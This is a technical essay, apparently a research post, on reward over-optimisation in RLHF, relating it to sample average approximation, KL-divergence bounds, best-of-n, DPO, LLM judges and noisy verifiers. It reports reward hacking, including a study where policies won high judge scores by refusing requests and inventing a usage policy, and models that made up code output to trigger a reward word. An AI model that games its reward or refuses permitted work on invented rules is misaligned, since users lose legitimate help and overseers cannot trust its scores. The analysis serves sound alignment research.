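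The other proof uses a model family that contains the truth, but with regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero to prevent overfitting. Suppose an agency has sent almost all refugees to city B and very few to city A. A refugee's outcome is b·x in either city, where x is a personal characteristic with an average of zero. With so few people in city A, it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters everywhere or only in city B, so ridge regression splits the effect evenly between a general effect and one specific to city B. Its predictions for city B are right, but in city A it gives x only half its real effect. It therefore predicts that people with a negative x would do better in city A, and that sending them there would raise the average outcome by about 0.2b compared with sending everyone to city B. The real gain is zero. A model fitted to new data makes the same split.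 With enough people in both cities the bias would disappear, but in the proof city A's share shrinks as the data grow.

The researchers then simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, with no placement policy able to change the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place another 1,000, repeating the evaluation 250 times. Using the method of an influential study of refugee placement, they found an apparent employment gain of around 60%, which is within the range of published estimates for such policies (22% to 75%). Evaluating the policy with models retrained on resampled data reduced this false gain, but much of it remained. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false, and later work by the influential study's team supports its results with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

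For RLHF, this work strengthens the sampling-error account by showing that an optimiser can find large errors in a model that is accurate on average, because the errors lie where data are scarce. But it also weakens the account, because the errors in both proofs are systematic. A fresh sample of the same kind would reproduce them, so the optimiser is exploiting a bias in the model rather than chance error in the sample.

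### How fast selected error can grow

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit on the bias that selection can cause. One of their examples is a scientist who measures 2,000 genes and reports the one most correlated with weight loss. The limit depends on the mutual information I, in nats, between the scientist's choice and the noise in the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on that noise. If the noise in each estimate is sub-Gaussian with scale σ (roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ), the average bias is at most σ√(2I).

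If a scientist chooses the gene before seeing the data, I = 0 and the estimate has no bias. Picking the highest of 1,000 equally good, independent estimates gives I = log 1,000 and bounds the bias at 3.72σ. Picking at random from the ten highest lowers the bound to 3.03σ. If each estimate is an average of N observations, σ is proportional to 1/√N, so the bound shrinks as N grows.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the corresponding bound for tuned policies, with KL divergence in place of mutual information. Mroueh uses it to bound the gain in reward, but the same mathematics works for any function of the response, including the error e.

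To derive it, shift e so that its average under the starting policy is zero. The shortfall is then simply E_π[e]. Suppose that e is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the starting policy, which means that for every t

E_π₀[exp(t·e)] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

The proof needs one general inequality, which follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(f)].

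To show this, we can move the KL divergence to the left side, which then equals the average of log(exp(f)·π₀/π) under π. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of exp(f)·π₀/π under π is at most the average of exp(f) under π₀.

Now write K for the KL divergence and set f = t·e for some positive t. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by t gives

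E_π[e] ≤ K/t + t·s²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where each term equals half of s√(2K). Therefore

E_π[e] ≤ s√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues use the same steps to limit the gain in true reward.

Best-of-n with n = 1,000 provides a check on the bound. Its KL divergence is 5.91 nats, so the bound is 3.44s. If all responses are equally good and the errors are normal, best-of-n picks the response with the largest of 1,000 errors, which averages 3.24s, about 6% below the bound. Under the same assumptions, the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective reaches the bound exactly. With a penalty of weight β, that policy raises the average error by s²/β and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats. Substituting that divergence for K in s√(2K) also gives s²/β.

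The shortfall is smaller when the responses differ in quality, because selection then partly favours responses that are better. If the true rewards are also normal, with the same spread as the errors and independent of them, the selected error for n = 1,000 falls from 3.24s to 2.29s.

The bound fails if extreme errors are too common. Suppose that errors are usually about one point, but one in 100 million of the starting policy's responses has an error of 10,000 points. Tuning could raise the frequency of such responses to one in 100, and the average error by about 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats from the starting policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a KL limit does not control the proxy reward when extreme scores are this common. They recommend limiting the Rényi divergence,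 a relative of KL divergence that can penalise large increases in probability much more heavily. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2 nats. In their experiments, such limits reduced the inflation of the proxy reward and kept it closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

In the example of 1,000 answers, each score comes from 100 independent comparisons, so its error is nearly normal. A neural reward model's errors may not be nearly normal, since they may be far larger on unusual responses.

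### Why square-root growth does not reveal the cause

The derivation of s√(2K) holds for any fixed error with scale s, whether or not the error comes from sampling. Suppose that a reward model overrates long responses, adding s points for each standard deviation of extra length, and that lengths under the starting policy are normally distributed. This error is normal with scale s, like the sampling errors in the best-of-n check. If the responses are otherwise equally good, best-of-n with n = 1,000 again produces a shortfall of 3.24s. But if the error arises because the labellers themselves favour length, collecting more comparisons from them would not reduce the shortfall.

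A shortfall that grows with the square root of KL divergence is therefore compatible with selected sampling error but is not evidence for it over the alternatives. Gao and colleagues also found that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters tuned against the same reward model. This is consistent with the bound, which depends on the reward model's errors and the KL divergence and not directly on the size of the policy, but it would be equally consistent with errors that came from biased labellers.

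Russo and Zou's bound limits only the part of the shortfall that comes from sampling noise, while the KL bound limits all of it. Russo and Zou's σ measures how much the estimate for one option would vary if the scientist collected the data again, whereas the s in the KL bound measures how much a single fitted model's errors vary from one response to another. The two are the same in the example of 1,000 answers, where every score has its own independent sampling error. In the length example, the error is the same in every dataset, so it adds nothing to σ but determines s.

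### Predictions

If selected sampling error causes the shortfall, developers should be able to change its size in predictable ways. The table applies this account to the example of 1,000 equally good answers, showing how often the chosen answer seems to beat the reference answer when the true rate is 50%.

| Change to the example | Predicted effect on the shortfall | Apparent win rate |
|---|---|---|
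| None | | 66% |
| Search 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 | grows slowly | 71% |
| Collect 400 comparisons per answer instead of 100 | halves | 58% |
| Average the scores of four models, each fitted to its own 100 comparisons per answer | halves | 58% |
| Compare the chosen answer with the reference 100 more times | disappears | 50% |

The prediction about search is the least informative, because optimisation will exploit any error that varies between responses. The prediction about data is more useful. If the reward model can represent the true reward, sampling error should shrink as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. An error that remains after a large increase in data of the same kind has some other source.

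Averaging works because reward models fitted to independent samples have independent sampling errors. If one model overrates an answer by chance, a model fitted to separate comparisons is as likely to underrate it as to overrate it. Developers can test this without averaging by tuning a policy against one reward model and scoring its responses with another. If the first model's errors came only from sampling, the second model's scores should not be inflated on average.

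Fresh human labels on the tuned policy's responses would also expose selected sampling error, along with many other errors, including the straight line's false prediction in the dosing example. The most informative test compares these labels with scores from both the original reward model and a second one. If the second model's scores match the new labels and the first model's don't, the inflated scores came from chance in the first sample. If both models' scores are too high to the same degree, sampling error is not the explanation.

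## Whether it matters that a reward model is a fixed function

One objection to the comparison is that sampling gives a new random estimate at every evaluation, while a reward model never changes. Errors that change each time average out, so an optimiser can't exploit them for long. On this view, SAA can't explain what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's fixed errors.

The objection is correct about stochastic approximation but not about SAA. In SAA, as Shapiro describes it, the planner either stores the sample or regenerates it from the same random numbers. A shopkeeper who evaluates a stock level twice against the same 25 days of records therefore gets the same cost both times, just as a reward model gives a response the same score every time.

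Drawing a new sample at each step does not in itself use data more accurately. In the earlier problem of guessing an average under squared loss, if stochastic approximation moves the guess 1/t of the way towards the t-th draw, the guess after 25 draws is exactly their mean, which is also SAA's answer. Shapiro notes that the two methods are equivalent in large samples whenever the true cost is smooth, the best option is unique and the step sizes are optimal. But after 25 draws, stochastic approximation takes a 26th and its error keeps shrinking, whereas further optimisation of the sample average only fits the same 25 draws more exactly.

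### Fixed and fresh errors

In the earlier example, 1,000 equally good responses each have a true reward of 0 and a score with a normal error of standard deviation 1. If the errors are fixed, the response with the largest error scores about +3.2 every time the policy produces it. Training keeps reinforcing that response, and if the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy converges on it.

Now suppose that every evaluation has a fresh error. The winner of a single round still scores 3.2 points too high, but its expected score in the next round is 0, and a different response will probably come first. If developers average each response's scores, the highest of the 1,000 averages is about 0.32 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000, whereas with fixed errors it would still be 3.2. A policy trained in large steps might shift towards one response after a few lucky scores, but that response would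 have no lasting advantage and the expected proxy reward would not rise.

Fresh errors do make good responses harder to find. If the true rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winner of one round has a true reward of about 2.3, while the best response has about 3.2. Averaging each response's scores over 100 rounds closes nearly all of this gap if the errors are fresh, but none of it if they are fixed.

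### What each method redraws

An optimisation routine can use random draws and still optimise a fixed function. The shopkeeper could pick one of the 25 recorded days at random, adjust the stock level slightly to suit it, and repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments. The stock level would still approach the SAA answer, because the 25 days never change.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model works in the same way. Each step uses new prompts and newly generated responses, so the algorithm is a form of stochastic approximation. But it maximises the average of the proxy reward r̂. More steps give a better estimate of that average but don't correct the errors in r̂.

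Best-of-n makes only one selection per prompt, so its winner is equally overrated whether the scorer's errors are fixed or drawn afresh each time it scores a response. The two cases differ only if developers score the winner again. A reward model would then give the same inflated score, while a scorer with fresh errors would on average give the true one.

| Method | What stays fixed | What is new |
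|---|---|---|
| SAA | all N draws | nothing |
| Stochastic approximation | the distribution of outcomes | draws at every step |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | the reward model's errors | prompts and responses at every step |
| Best-of-n | the reward model's errors | n responses, once per prompt |
| Direct preference optimisation | the M comparisons | nothing |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge that samples its reasoning | the judge's lasting errors | prompts, responses and the judge's reasoning |

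### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant.

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can then fit the policy directly by minimising

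−(1/M) · Σᵢ log σ(β · log[π(aᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ)] − β · log[π(bᵢ)/π₀(bᵢ)]).

This is SAA with the policy's parameters as the decision, although the average is of the log-loss on comparisons and not of response quality.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, so it does not require a separate, frozen reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They tested DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. They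 saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a different model and a dataset of conversations.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls such humped curves common in this family of methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a comparison in which online versions of these methods, which train on newly generated responses, also over-optimised but performed better at the same KL divergence.

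In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, policies with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. During a first pass every comparison is new to the preference training, so training up to that point resembles stochastic approximation more than repeated optimisation of a fixed sample. Reusing the same comparisons therefore can't explain the decline, although the policy had still seen only a finite number of them.

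Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate, with all three measured on held-out data. If the only problem were a gap between the sampled loss and the expected loss, a lower held-out loss should have meant better summaries. This counts against selected sampling error as a full explanation of over-optimisation in DPO.

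### Judges that sample their reasoning

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model that acts as a judge, often one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Because the judge samples this reasoning, the same response can get different scores. Each score then has three parts:

score = true quality + lasting error + fresh noise.

Averaging k scores of the same response divides the variance of the fresh noise by k and leaves the lasting error unchanged.

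In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured both kinds of error by having 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Differences in overall severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variance in scores, but a judge's severity shifts all its scores together, so it doesn't favour any essay. Disagreements between judges about particular essays made up 14.3%, and differences between repeated scores from the same judge made up 7.8%. About 65% of the error that could favour one essay over another was therefore lasting, and 35% was fresh. The lasting share may be higher, because the analysis would count an error common to all 12 judges as a real difference between essays. The judges gave only scores, so the proportions could differ for judges that also write out their reasoning.

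For the 1,000 equally good responses, we can use similar proportions and give the lasting error a standard deviation of 0.8 and the fresh noise 0.6, for a total standard deviation of 1. The winner of a single round looks 3.2 points too good, of which 2.1 points are lasting error and 1.2 are noise. If the judge scores every response 16 times and developers average the scores, the winner looks only 2.6 points too good, but 2.5 of those points are lasting error. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Here, averaging makes the scores more accurate overall but also helps the optimiser find the responses that the judge consistently overrates.

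Other measurements also find both parts:

- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges to compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority. Some of this came from the order of the responses, which varied between trials.
- *OSReward* (2026) found that rerunning a judge of computer-use tasks changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Different judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and a vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge.
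- In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between repeated runs of one judge.

When verdicts are either right or wrong, repeated voting can make a persistent error worse. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a question, a majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 10% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran a reasoning judge nine times on each of a set of grading criteria for coding tasks. The judge was right more often than not on 80.2% of the criteria and wrong more often than not on the other 19.8%, where more votes would make a wrong majority more likely.

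Even many repeats can miss some errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only the noise from sampling the output, and not the error that comes from the judge's particular instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Reasoning may also increase the share of error that persists across repeats. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models answering questions were wrong less often when they reasoned, but that their remaining errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answers. The study did not test judges, so it is unclear whether they behave the same way.

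Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges with and without reasoning, using a larger model as the gold judge. They scored each response by averaging the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. This made a judge without reasoning a fixed function, while a reasoning judge still had fresh noise from its sampled reasoning. Policies trained against judges without reasoning over-optimised: their scores from the training judge kept rising while their gold scores began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges achieved very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge made the same error as the training judges, so its scores did not reveal the problem. The policies had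 found a lasting error despite the fresh noise in the judges' reasoning. The experiment can't show how much the noise mattered, because the reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

### Policies trained with random reward errors

A cleaner test is to add errors to a reward that is otherwise correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did this with arithmetic problems, where a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. In some runs they changed rewards at random. In others they always rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. The trained models then solved the following shares of new problems:

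| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers rewarded, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of correct answers rejected, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Every answer containing "Certainly" rewarded | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Every answer containing "python" rewarded | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward. With "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training went almost as well as with correct rewards. A wrong answer containing the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1.

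Random errors do less harm because they shrink the reward for being right without favouring any particular wrong answer. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the average reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a correct one. Correct answers still earn more on average as long as the difference, 1 − a − b, is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming problems by flipping verdicts independently. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, a model trained with a difference of 0.3 still learned, but solved only about 15% of the problems, compared with 21% for one trained with correct verdicts.

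In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) decided at random, each time a prompt came up, whether to reverse the test results for all its responses. With a 20% chance of reversal, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score was within one point of the 89 out of 100 it reached without noise, and with a 30% chance it was about two points lower, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. They say these experiments don't represent a checker with persistent blind spots.

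Random errors usually only slow learning, but there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report one model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, and losses of up to 30.7 points in a study with a fixed training length and a KL penalty. They also describe a case where entirely random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, for reasons researchers still dispute. Across the survey, though, the worst failures came from errors that the policy could learn to trigger. These studies used right-or-wrong checks rather than reward models fitted to preferences, so they test the mechanism but not RLHF itself. The evidence about that mechanism is fairly strong that lasting errors are the dangerous ones, and both a reward model and a sample average have them.

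### Where a reward model differs from a sample average

The analogy's weaknesses lie in how the fixed function gets its values, not in its being fixed. Because the cost function in SAA is known, a shopkeeper can work out what a stock level of 40 would have cost on each of the 25 recorded days, even if the shop has never stocked more than 10. Every option gets a score from all N draws. A reward model has direct evidence only about the responses that labellers compared, and its score for any other response is an extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of their smaller DPO-trained models followed response length more closely than those of larger ones, which suggests that weaker models extrapolate from simple features. The σ/√N rule for the error in a sample average gives no guarantee about extrapolated scores.

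The proof of SAA's optimistic bias also requires unbiased estimates, but fitted scores may be biased. Suppose a response has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer each time labellers compare the two, and they do so ten times. There is a 35% chance that the response wins all ten comparisons. If it does, maximum likelihood with a separate score for each response gives it an infinite score. Developers can prevent this with regularisation, but regularisation pulls the scores of good responses towards zero.

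Because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, its errors follow features of the text. The errors in SAA are also related, because all options are evaluated on the same draws, but that relationship comes from a known cost function, whereas in a reward model it depends on what the network has learned. If the model gives 0.1 points too much for each bullet point, a response with 30 bullet points scores 3 points too high, and a policy can exploit the same error on every prompt. The policy can raise its score by adding a few bullet points and then adding more, without having to find one overrated response among 1,000.

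Finally, comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, while a sample average estimates each option's objective value directly. The arbitrary zero point is harmless, but comparisons that fall into separate groups cause a more serious problem. Suppose labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. Adding 5 points to the rewards of both C and D would fit the data equally well, but could move a policy from A to C. The gap between the pairs then depends on the network and its training, and more comparisons within each pair would not determine it.

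DPO has the same freedom, which leaves the policy itself undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, where labellers compare the first two twice, prefer each one once, and never see the third. If the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does the same. A policy that gives them 45% each and the third 10% therefore minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%.

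## Whether sampling error can make true quality fall

Selecting for sampling error explains why the proxy reward rises more than the true reward, but over-optimisation requires the true reward to fall. It can't fall in the example of 1,000 equally good answers. When answers differ in quality, whether it falls depends on how the errors are distributed and on whether poor answers have larger errors than good ones.

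### The experiments by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of such a fall. They started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained to imitate human-written answers, and generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs. They set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

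Under both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β·d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and return to zero after 25 nats. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The PPO formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

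The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Larger proxy models gave higher gold rewards, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With PPO, they could use the same α for proxies of every size.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. Of 10 responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 responses described a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward to −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55.

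They also varied the policy size and the KL penalty. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the shortfall. They warn that the penalty results may be sensitive to the training settings.

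PPO and best-of-n look more alike if we measure optimisation by proxy reward instead of KL divergence. PPO at first needed a larger gain in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

The experiments that varied the number of comparisons are the most relevant to sampling error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Above that, more data improved all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. For a proxy with 12 million parameters, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β did not change as smoothly with data as with model size.

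The researchers then checked whether the proxies trained on little data had not trained for long enough. They compared one pass through 2,000 comparisons, four passes through the same 2,000, and one pass through 8,000. The test log-losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Only the additional comparisons improved the gold reward after optimisation. The last two runs had the same number of training steps, so the benefit came from new information.

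That result fits the sampling-error account, which predicts that new comparisons help and repeated ones don't. It also fits the coverage account, because 8,000 comparisons include more kinds of response than 2,000 do. The extra comparisons helped by narrowing down which reward functions fit the data, not by averaging out labelling mistakes, since the gold model's labels contained no noise.

The experiments use the gold reward model in place of human labellers, so they can't detect any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues regard that gap as a separate source of over-optimisation.

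### Why independent normal error never produces a fall

The simple model that Gao and colleagues analysed, with independent normal error, shows what sampling error can do by itself. Write X for a response's true reward and Z for the error, both normal with a mean of zero. A response with proxy reward c then has an expected true reward of

E[X | X + Z = c] = b·c, where b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

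To derive this, split the true reward into b·(X + Z) and a remainder, X − b·(X + Z). The covariance of the remainder with the proxy reward is

Var(X) − b·(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0.

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the proxy reward is, so the expected true reward is b·c.

If X and Z each have a variance of 1, then b is one half and the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. With n = 1,000 samples, the highest proxy reward averages 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, and the true reward of the chosen response averages half of that, 2.3. With 60,000 samples, these averages rise to about 6.0 and 3.0. The true reward's shortfall from the proxy reward grows from 2.3 to 3.0, but the chosen response also gets better.

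True reward still rises with proxy reward when the errors are larger. If the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, b would be 0.1, so each extra point of proxy reward would add 0.1 points of true reward. Gao and colleagues showed that nearly the same formula holds when the error is confined to a narrow range, even if it isn't normal.

They concluded that since the gold reward did fall in their experiments, either the errors broke these assumptions or some other mechanism caused the fall. Their main explanation is that the proxy fails on responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the proxy may learn to keep rewarding length even after more text stops helping. They did not test this explanation against other kinds of error.

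### Uneven error

A fall in best-of-n has a simple precondition. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank responses by proxy reward and consider the average true reward Q(u) at each position u, where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 the top. Since the position of the best of n responses has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, its expected true reward is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

A larger n makes the winner more likely to come from the top of the ranking. With n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. A larger n can lower the expected true reward only if Q decreases somewhere in the ranking, meaning that responses with higher scores there are worse on average.

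Errors in the reward model can make true quality fall even if they average zero for every response. Suppose 99% of the starting policy's responses have true rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1% all have a true reward of −2, and their scores have normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. This reward model would do very well on an ordinary test because it ranks more than 99% of random pairs correctly.

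We can approximate the result of best-of-n in four steps, taking n = 1,000 as the example:

1. About 990 of the responses have exact scores. The best of them has a true reward m of about 3.24 on average.
2. A response from the noisy 1% outscores it with probability q = 1 − Φ((m + 2)/4), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here q is 1 − Φ(1.31), or 9.5%.
3. There are about 10 noisy responses, so the chance that at least one of them outscores all the others is 1 − exp(−0.01·n·q), or 61%.
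4. The chosen response has a true reward of −2 in those cases and about 3.24 in the remaining 39%, which averages out at roughly zero.

The same steps for other values of n give these results:

| Samples n | Best response with an exact score | Chance that a noisy response wins | Proxy reward of winner | True reward of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
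| 1,000 | 3.2 | 61% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 99.9% | 8.0 | −2.0 |

Chance errors alone produce over-optimisation here. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks between 50 and 100 samples and then falls far below its starting average of about zero.

The noisy responses get the highest scores because the largest of m normal values lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. As more responses are sampled, the highest score in a group with a standard deviation of 4 therefore eventually overtakes the highest in a group with a standard deviation of 1, even if the first group is much smaller and has a lower average.

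Tuning with a KL penalty has the same effect. In this example, weakening the penalty from β = 2 to β = 1 lowers the ideal policy's average true reward from 0.44 to −1.1.

Sample average approximation (SAA) can fail in this way too. If an option's cost has a standard deviation of 20, its average over 25 draws has a standard error of 4. A planner who compares many steady options and a few bad, volatile ones will probably choose a volatile one if the search is wide enough. In Kleywegt and Shapiro's problem, for instance, adding the two risky options to the safe one raises the true cost of SAA's choice from 0 to about 1.

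If the errors come from sampling, more data of the same kind will postpone the fall and eventually prevent it. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation of the noisy scores to 2, and the true reward would then peak at about 3,000 samples instead of fewer than 100. With sixteen times as much data, the standard deviation would be 1 and the true reward would not fall at any n.

Errors on mediocre responses can be enough to cancel the benefit of selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true rewards are standard normal. The proxy is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise its error has a standard deviation of 2. As selection becomes stricter, mediocre responses with noisy scores crowd out the excellent ones, and the average true reward of the selected responses goes back to zero.

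Gui and colleagues proved a general version for normally distributed errors whose size depends on the true reward. As n grows, the selected response's true reward approaches whatever level has the largest errors. If that level is below average, selecting from many samples is worse than choosing at random. They simulated 12 such cases with up to 512 samples. The true reward fell in four of the six cases where the worst responses had the largest errors, and in none of the six where the best responses had the largest errors. In one of the four cases where it fell, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

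Real reward models often have the kind of unevenness that leads to a fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed problems with answers that a program can check. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, and right answers have the higher average but wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The highest-scored wrong answer catches up with the highest-scored right one at roughly

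n = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2·(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores. If right answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, it happens at about 7.

They then measured the scores that six reward models gave to mathematics answers, for each of three combinations of dataset and answering model. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Yet accuracy across all their problems generally kept rising up to 8,192 samples. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the problems where they identified reward hacking, however, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The formula assumes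 that scores are normally distributed, but real scores may not be in the extreme tail, where the selected answer comes from.

A larger spread in the scores of wrong answers may reflect real differences in quality rather than sampling error. Some wrong answers contain a small slip and others are nonsense, so even an accurate reward model would give them widely varying scores. Scores from several reward models, each fitted to a separate set of comparisons, would show how much of the spread is due to chance.

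### Heavy-tailed error

Even if the errors are independent of quality, the true reward can fall when extreme errors are common enough. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose half of all responses are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds an independent error to each. A right answer with a score of s must have an error of s − 1, and a wrong one must have an error of s. How much a high score tells us therefore depends on how much likelier the smaller error is:

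- With a standard normal error, an error of 3 is about 33 times as likely as an error of 4, so a response with a score of 4 is right 97% of the time. The ratio keeps growing with the score, and the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 100%.
- With a Laplace error, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, the ratio is the same for every score above 1. If the scale is 1, that ratio is e, or 2.72, and accuracy levels off at 73%.
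- With a Student-t error with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the ratio approaches one. A response with a score of 100 is right only 51% of the time, and accuracy eventually falls back towards 50%. Gui and colleagues calculated that accuracy is highest at n = 11.

They also identified the exact condition under which independent errors cannot make the expected true reward fall as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true rewards. The error's density must be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. The average of many independent comparisons has a nearly normal error, so ordinary sampling error of equal size for every response should produce a shortfall but not make the expected true reward fall.

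Kwa and colleagues studied heavy tails under a KL penalty. Their main theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite average. They proved that, for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of quality.

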